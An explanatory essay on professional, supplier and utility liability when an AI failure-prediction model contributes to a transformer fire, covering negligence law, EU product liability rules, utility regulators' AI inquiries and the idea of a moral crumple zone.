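American licensing boards are at least discussing AI. According to NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025), it was one of two topics at workshops for engineers and surveyors during the council's annual meeting in August 2025. Delegates from 67 of the council's 69 member boards attended the meeting.

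### Complaints and discipline

There appears to be no published case of a licensing body disciplining an engineer over the use of AI. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because a licensing body can leave the software out of a short public notice. In the summer of 2026, Engineers and Geoscientists BC cancelled one engineer's registration over his services for an export facility in North Vancouver and suspended another engineer for four months. In its brief announcements, it didn't mention AI or describe how the engineers did the work.

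A complaint about AI will probably reach a board as a complaint about a long-standing kind of misconduct, such as producing a design that broke the code or sealing work the engineer didn't supervise. APEGA says it will review complaints about using or developing AI as it would any other complaint. PEGNL tells engineers they can't blame the software. Its complaints committee will look at where the data came from or how the engineer assessed the vendor, what the engineer verified, how closely the engineer supervised the work, and what the report disclosed about AI.

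The committee will expect more or less of this evidence depending on the type of tool, but PEGNL doesn't say how much is enough. An engineer who caught 90% of a tool's errors but missed the one with serious consequences might still have done better than most colleagues. The board would have to decide whether missing it was unskilled practice or bad luck, and it would have little to compare the work with because there are so few published examples of how engineers check AI.

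## Who is held accountable when an automated tool errs

Licensing boards can stop an engineer from practising, but they don't compensate anyone. People injured when a transformer fails have to claim under the general law, usually against companies. Separate regulators decide what utilities must do.

Suppose a utility licenses a failure-prediction model from a software supplier and hires a consulting firm to plan inspections with it. One of the utility's transformers stands in a substation beside a row of shops. In February, a laboratory finds that the ethylene in the transformer's oil has tripled in three months, but the result goes into a database that the model doesn't use. In March, the model gives the transformer a 0.2% chance of failing within a year and labels it healthy. The firm's engineer, who has ten hours to decide when to inspect 300 transformers, postpones this one's inspection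 until the following year.

One evening in August, the control room receives a high-temperature alarm. The operator leaves the transformer in service after seeing that the tool still rates it as healthy. The transformer bursts 25 minutes later. Burning oil injures two passers-by and one of the utility's electricians, and destroys a resident's car and a shop's stock.

### What negligence requires

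In most countries with English-style law, injured people would rely mainly on negligence claims. They would have to prove a duty, a breach, causation and loss.

A duty is a legal obligation to take care not to harm the claimant. The passers-by should have little trouble showing that they were owed one, because anyone can foresee that a burning transformer may hurt people next to it. Someone hurt by the power cut would find this harder. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against the utility Consolidated Edison by a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout. The landlord, not the tenant, was the utility's customer for the lighting on the stairs, and the court did not want the utility to be liable to everyone in a blacked-out city.

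A breach is a failure to meet the standard of care. American judges sometimes approach this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. This closely resembles the rule for deciding whether an inspection is worth its cost, except that L includes harm to other people. Suppose an inspection costs $5,000 and a failure costs $500,000. One failure in ten at this site also injures people, at a cost of $10 million. The average loss per failure is then $1.5 million.

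| Chance of failure within a year | Expected loss without an inspection | Was it reasonable to postpone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, from the model | $3,000 | Yes |
| 3%, allowing for the ethylene | $45,000 | No |

The claim against the engineer depends largely on whether the engineer should have known about the laboratory result. Courts judge professionals mainly by what competent colleagues would have done, not by arithmetic alone, and those colleagues may not check laboratory results either.

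Causation means that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. Suppose there was a 60% chance that an inspection in March would have found the fault, and a 70% chance that the utility would then have repaired it before August. The chance that an inspection would have prevented the fire is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would reject the claim, even if postponing the inspection was careless. A utility with a long repair queue could therefore cite its own delays to defend the engineer, although those delays might themselves be a breach by the utility.

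The loss here includes the injuries and the damaged property. Courts in England and the United States generally don't award negligence damages for lost income alone, so a restaurant that only had to close for the evening would probably get nothing.

### Careless use and failure to use

Engineers could fall short of the standard of care by using AI badly or by not using it at all. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed both possibilities in a July 2026 statement on the law of England and Wales. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks professionals may be liable if they choose an unsuitable tool, don't investigate or test it properly, or don't verify its output. They may also be liable for not adopting a tool that has become standard in their profession.

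SCL's list of professions includes architects and surveyors but not engineers, though the reasoning seems to apply equally to them. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is not legally binding, so it is influential guidance at most.

Under an old American precedent, a company can be liable for not using a new device. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Radios were cheap, and nobody doubted that a forecast would have kept the tugs in port.

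The evidence for failure-prediction models is much weaker, since even PG&E couldn't yet say whether its own model was worth the cost. An engineer who keeps a sound inspection schedule without such a model should be fairly safe from this kind of claim for now. That would change if several utilities published good results that also counted the failures their models missed, and most other utilities then bought similar tools.

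An engineer who has a tool and overrules it is more exposed to blame. If the model had raised an alarm about the transformer and the engineer had ignored it, the alarm would look damning after the fire. The engineer could answer that most of the model's alarms are false, but an inspection can still be worth the money. A better defence would be that the crews could make only 200 inspections, and that the 200 transformers they visited had higher scores or stood in more dangerous places.

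### What each party would have to answer for

The table sets out what the injured people would have to prove, in addition to their losses.

| Party | What they would have to show |
|---|---|
| Engineer | A competent engineer would have found the laboratory result or questioned the score, and an inspection would probably have prevented the fire |
| Consulting firm, the engineer's employer | The engineer was negligent at work, or the firm itself provided too little time, training or information |
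| Software supplier | It owed them a duty and was careless in building, testing or describing the model; or the model was defective, where the law treats software as a product |
| Utility | It was careless in running the substation or approving the tool, or it was legally responsible for the firm's carelessness |
| Control-room operator | A competent operator would have disconnected the transformer within 25 minutes, and this would probably have prevented the injuries |

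The failure alone doesn't prove that the engineer was careless, because anyone who uses such a model correctly will still miss some failures. The injured people would have to find a fault in the inspection procedure or in how the engineer followed it. The engineer would have a good defence if the utility had told the firm that the model used every test result, but a poor one if the engineer knew that laboratory results were kept elsewhere and didn't look at them.

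Under vicarious liability, the firm can be liable for harm its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if its managers did everything right. SCL reports that the taskforce thinks this can't extend to an AI system, because a system has no legal personality and can't owe a duty. If the model had cancelled the inspection by itself in closed-loop use, there would be no careless decision by an employee in March for which the firm could be liable. The injured people would have to base their claim on the actions of whoever approved the tool or set its limits, perhaps years earlier.

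A utility is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so it might argue that the firm alone should pay. But some duties are non-delegable, so a company remains responsible for them whoever does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that, in its final statement, the taskforce expanded its discussion of how these duties apply to AI harms. The passers-by would argue that keeping dangerous equipment safe beside a public street is such a duty. They could also argue that the utility was itself negligent because it approved a model without finding out which records it read. This is probably their most promising claim.

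Mondaq (2026), in an overview for power generators, adds that an injured person might also sue over an abnormally dangerous activity, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Such a claim would be hard to win here, because many American courts have refused to treat ordinary electricity supply as abnormally dangerous.

The electrician is in a different position from the passers-by. In most American states, employees receive workers' compensation whoever was at fault, and in return generally can't sue their employer for negligence. The electrician could still sue the consulting firm and the software supplier, and would have reason to if workers' compensation didn't cover the full loss.

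The claim against the operator may be the weakest, even though the operator had the last chance to prevent the injuries. Disconnecting a transformer can overload its neighbours, so the operator would first have needed to check the N-1 criterion. If the utility instructed operators to treat a temperature alarm as a likely sensor fault whenever the tool showed a healthy transformer, the blame lies with its procedures. The fire might have started even if the operator had disconnected the transformer, since hot oil doesn't cool much in 25 minutes.

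### Suppliers and contract limits

The taskforce thinks that developers of tools built for one particular job may often owe a duty of care to people injured as a result, and that developers of general-purpose models are less exposed when customers use them in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what the system does autonomously, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The invented supplier could point out that its model only advised an engineer, who made the decision.

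The contract between the supplier and the utility usually decides which of them pays. A typical software contract limits the supplier's total liability, often to one year's fees, and excludes indirect losses such as lost revenue. Suppose the utility pays $200,000 a year, the injuries and damage come to $12 million, and a court finds the utility 50% responsible, the supplier 30% and the firm 20%. The supplier's share would be $3.6 million, but a limit of one year's fees would be $200,000.

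| | Without a contract limit | With a $200,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | $6.0 million | $9.4 million |
| Supplier | $3.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Consulting firm | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |

This assumes that the injured people recover everything from the utility, which then claims the others' shares from them, and that the limit applies to those claims. The limit doesn't bind the passers-by, who never signed the contract and could sue the supplier directly. Under English law, a business also can't use a contract term to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

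Suppliers have a reasonable argument for some limit on their liability. The model for the earlier fleet of 10,000 transformers misses ten failures a year even when it works as described. If the supplier had to pay $500,000 for each, it would owe $5 million a year on a $200,000 contract, and would either raise its price many times over or leave the market. But this argument applies only to expected errors, and doesn't justify protecting a supplier that knew its model ignored laboratory results and let customers believe otherwise. A utility could accept a low limit for ordinary missed failures and ask for a much higher one, or none, where the supplier has hidden a known weakness or changed the model without notice.

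English law offers little help to someone who can't prove that the supplier was careless. SCL reports that strict liability, which requires the claimant to prove only a defect and the harm it caused, typically applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. A model inside a transformer monitor could therefore be covered, but the same model on a website probably wouldn't be. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reconsidering this in a consultation that runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, according to its *Product liability* (2026). The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the commission proposes to treat software and AI systems as products and should publish its final report in late 2027.

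### Whether insurance would pay

Insurance may not cover a claim this large, although most companies expect it to. Mondaq warns that standard general liability and property policies may exclude AI-related losses, or contain cyber exclusions that leave gaps in cover.

The wording of an insurance exclusion could decide who pays for the transformer fire. An exclusion for generative AI shouldn't affect a claim about a failure-prediction model, since the model only produces a number. An exclusion for any loss "arising from artificial intelligence" might apply, even though the fire began with a worn transformer and a person postponed the inspection. The insurer would argue that the loss arose from the model's score, while the firm would attribute it to the engineer's judgement. In the negligence claim, however, the firm might prefer to blame the score, so it would have to be careful about what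 it said in each dispute.

Engineers can also lose cover for a decision after they make it. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the work was done. If the engineer postpones the inspection in March 2027 and the injured people sue in 2028, the 2028 policy applies. If the firm accepted an AI exclusion when it renewed in January 2028, it might have no cover for a decision that its insurer would have covered in 2027.

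An engineering firm should tell its insurer which AI tools it uses, ask in writing whether its policy covers negligent reliance on them, and keep the reply. The utility should ask the same about its own policy and its contractors' policies. A contract that makes a small consulting firm pay for a $12 million accident is worth little if the firm has $1 million of insurance.

### No decided cases on engineers

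There appears to be no published court decision on whether an engineer was negligent in using, or failing to use, AI. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) observes that few cases about AI harms of any kind have reached the courts. The shortage of cases doesn't mean the risk is small, because many construction and engineering disputes end in private settlement or arbitration, and serious accidents take years to come to trial.

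The closest legal decisions come from other fields. Several courts have criticised lawyers who cited cases that a language model had invented. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. These cases support the view that people and companies are responsible for the tools they use. But they give little guidance on how much checking a prediction needs, because an engineer can't look up whether a transformer will fail the way a lawyer can quickly look up whether a case exists.

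### The European Union's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes software a product under strict liability rules. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, including software that customers use over the internet.

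Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the new directive's start date may bring a product under the new rules. If a supplier replaces a tool's failure-prediction model in 2027, the new directive could apply even if the customer bought the tool in 2024.

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, though their heirs and insurers can take over a claim and an organisation can sue on their behalf. The directive also limits the kinds of harm that qualify for compensation. If the invented accident happened in the EU and the new rules applied to the model, those rules would treat the losses as follows.

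| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injuries to the passers-by and the electrician, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The resident's car | Yes, unless the resident used it only for work |
| The shop's stock | No, because it was exclusively for professional use |
| The utility's transformer | No |
| The restaurant's lost evening of business | No, because the restaurant suffered no injury or property damage |

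The passers-by would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the supplier presented the product and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so. That last factor seems to apply to a failure-prediction model that missed a failure. But no such model catches every failure, and if each miss made it defective, a supplier whose model prevented 40 failures a year would be liable for the ten it missed. A court might reasonably ask instead whether the model performed as well as the supplier claimed, and whether the supplier warned customers that "healthy" did not take laboratory results into account. It is unclear how courts will treat a product that works only some of the time.

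The directive makes it easier for the passers-by to prove their claim. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the supplier refuses, the court must presume that the model was defective. It must presume the same if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the passers-by need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

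A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The European Union removes that defence when the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, within the manufacturer's control. So if a model drifts out of date and the supplier could have updated it, the supplier can't escape liability just by showing that the model worked on the day of sale. The supplier may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can withhold that defence.

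A contract can't limit what the supplier owes the injured passers-by, and the supplier can't reduce their compensation by blaming the engineer. If the model's defect and the engineer's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the passers-by can recover from the supplier everything the directive covers. The supplier may then seek reimbursement from the firm or the utility if national law allows it.

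A utility that builds its own model can also be a manufacturer under the directive, because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining a purchased model on local data might count as a substantial modification if it increases the danger and changes the model's performance in a way that the supplier did not foresee in its risk assessment. Before retraining a purchased model, a utility should get the supplier's agreement and find out who will be responsible for the result.

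EU countries have to put the directive into effect through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so, and that five countries, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order third parties as well as defendants to disclose evidence. If the passers-by sued only the software supplier, a court could therefore also order the utility to disclose the transformer's maintenance records, subject to protections for trade secrets.

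### Duties on operating companies

In North America, NERC's reliability standards are the main binding rules for running the grid. They apply mostly to the high-voltage system, so they don't cover the small transformers on neighbourhood poles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees their enforcement. An article on Mondaq raises the question of whether a company faces the same penalties when an AI decision breaks a standard as when a human decision does. The safest assumption is that it does, because the company must meet the standards whatever method it uses. Even unintentional violations can lead to penalties, and the amount depends partly on the company's record, whether it reported the violation itself, and whether it had a compliance programme.

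For example, NERC sets maximum intervals for maintaining many of the relays and batteries that protect the high-voltage grid. If a model scored a relay as healthy and the utility postponed its test beyond the permitted interval, the utility would be in violation even if the relay worked. The standards don't set an interval for testing a transformer's oil, so the postponed inspection in the invented case might not violate any NERC standard. Any penalty also wouldn't compensate the injured people.

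NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to control who can access critical systems and to manage changes to them. Mondaq notes that complying may be hard for a company whose AI models change frequently. Such a company could freeze its models between approved updates.

State regulators have begun to ask utilities where they use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on it twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The review will examine how they use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that it covers gas, water and electric utilities. The utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which would have been due in mid-November. There seems to have been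 no press coverage of the filings, although some may already be in the commission's records. The commission intends to use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

Arizona began earlier but has asked for less. On 24 March 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a docket asking electric, gas and larger water companies about their use of AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). The commission promised a workshop before the end of the year, and Mondaq expected it in October, but there seems to be no report that it took place.

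Connecticut's attorney general and consumer advocate petitioned the state's utility regulator in October for an "extensive" review of AI in electric, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they requested details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the rules for its use, as well as information about outside vendors and maintenance technology in power plants.

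These inquiries are a sensible start, since a regulator can't write good rules without knowing which tools are in use. But an inventory would probably have listed the invented utility's model as "predictive maintenance, with human review" without revealing any problem. To find the weakness, a regulator would have to ask which records each tool doesn't use, how many failures it missed, and how much time reviewers have for each decision.

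The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias. Companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

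An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this category, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is also unclear which maintenance tools count as safety components. A controller that disconnects an overheating transformer looks like one, while a model that only suggests extra inspections probably isn't. But if a utility uses the same model to cancel inspections, people's safety depends on its score. The AI Act doesn't itself provide compensation, but if a supplier broke the Act's safety requirements, a court could presume its product defective under the product liability directive.

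### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

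One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the early blame fell on them, although they had acted on a misleading display. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but they had to suddenly take over a task that automation normally did for them, and the readings they had were confusing.

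In the invented case, the operator and the engineer are the likely crumple zones. An internal report could truthfully say that the operator ignored a temperature alarm and that the engineer signed the postponement. It might not mention that the supplier left the laboratory results out of the model, that the utility accepted this, or that the firm allowed two minutes per transformer.

Elish's examples show that this can happen, but a few famous accidents can't show how often. The theory also explains blame better than compensation. Injured people usually sue companies, which have more money and insurance than an engineer or operator, and vicarious liability makes employers pay for their staff's mistakes. The individual is more likely to lose a job, a licence or a reputation or, in an extreme case, to be prosecuted.

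The best reply to Elish is that naming a responsible person protects the public. If responsibility for the model is spread across a supplier, a consulting firm and three departments, each can assume that another has checked which records the model reads. An engineer whose name is on the approval has a strong reason to ask, and to refuse approval if the answer is unsatisfactory. After an accident, investigators also know whom to question. This is the reasoning behind the engineer's seal, and abandoning it because a tool is hard to understand would be a mistake.

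Both arguments can be right, depending on how much control the engineer has. A named engineer is a safeguard if they can stop the tool, but otherwise they are there mainly to take the blame, which doesn't benefit the public. Holding them responsible may even make another accident more likely, because the company can replace the engineer and keep the same procedure.

### Records, authority and time

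Engineers can be held accountable fairly only if there is a record of what they knew when they made the decision. For each postponed inspection, the file should include the score, the model's version, the data it used, any tests it left out, and the reason for postponing. The engineer should also have access to the tool's validation records. If the file contains only "model healthy, postponed", nobody can later tell a reasonable judgement from a careless one.

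Records are the best defence for an engineer who did careful work, and missing records rarely make a good impression on a judge. Records can also hurt a company that ignored a warning, and some managers may prefer to keep fewer because claimants could use them in court. The operator also needs a record of which alarms were on the screen, what the tool displayed and when each appeared. Without it, an investigator with months to study one temperature alarm may forget that it arrived among 40 others.

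Authority means the engineer can order an inspection despite a healthy score, and can suspend the tool, without first persuading whoever's budget pays for it. A manager who overrules the engineer should have to do so in writing and take responsibility for the result. The operator needs similar authority to disconnect a transformer that seems dangerous, even if the tool indicates otherwise and some customers lose power. A company that disciplines operators for unnecessary disconnections takes away much of that authority, even if its procedures grant it.

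Time is the easiest of the three to measure. The invented engineer had ten hours for 300 transformers, or two minutes each. If looking up one transformer's laboratory results takes five minutes, checking all 300 would take 25 hours. The engineer could not have done the work properly in ten, and the firm should answer for that. The engineer should still have said so before signing, because a signature implies that there was enough time.

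The firm might not need to pay for the extra 15 hours. A simple program could compare the list of postponed inspections with the laboratory's database and pick out every transformer whose gas levels were rising. If it found 12, the engineer could spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour. The transformer beside the shops would have been among those picked out, and if the engineer had postponed its inspection anyway, it would be fair to ask the engineer why.
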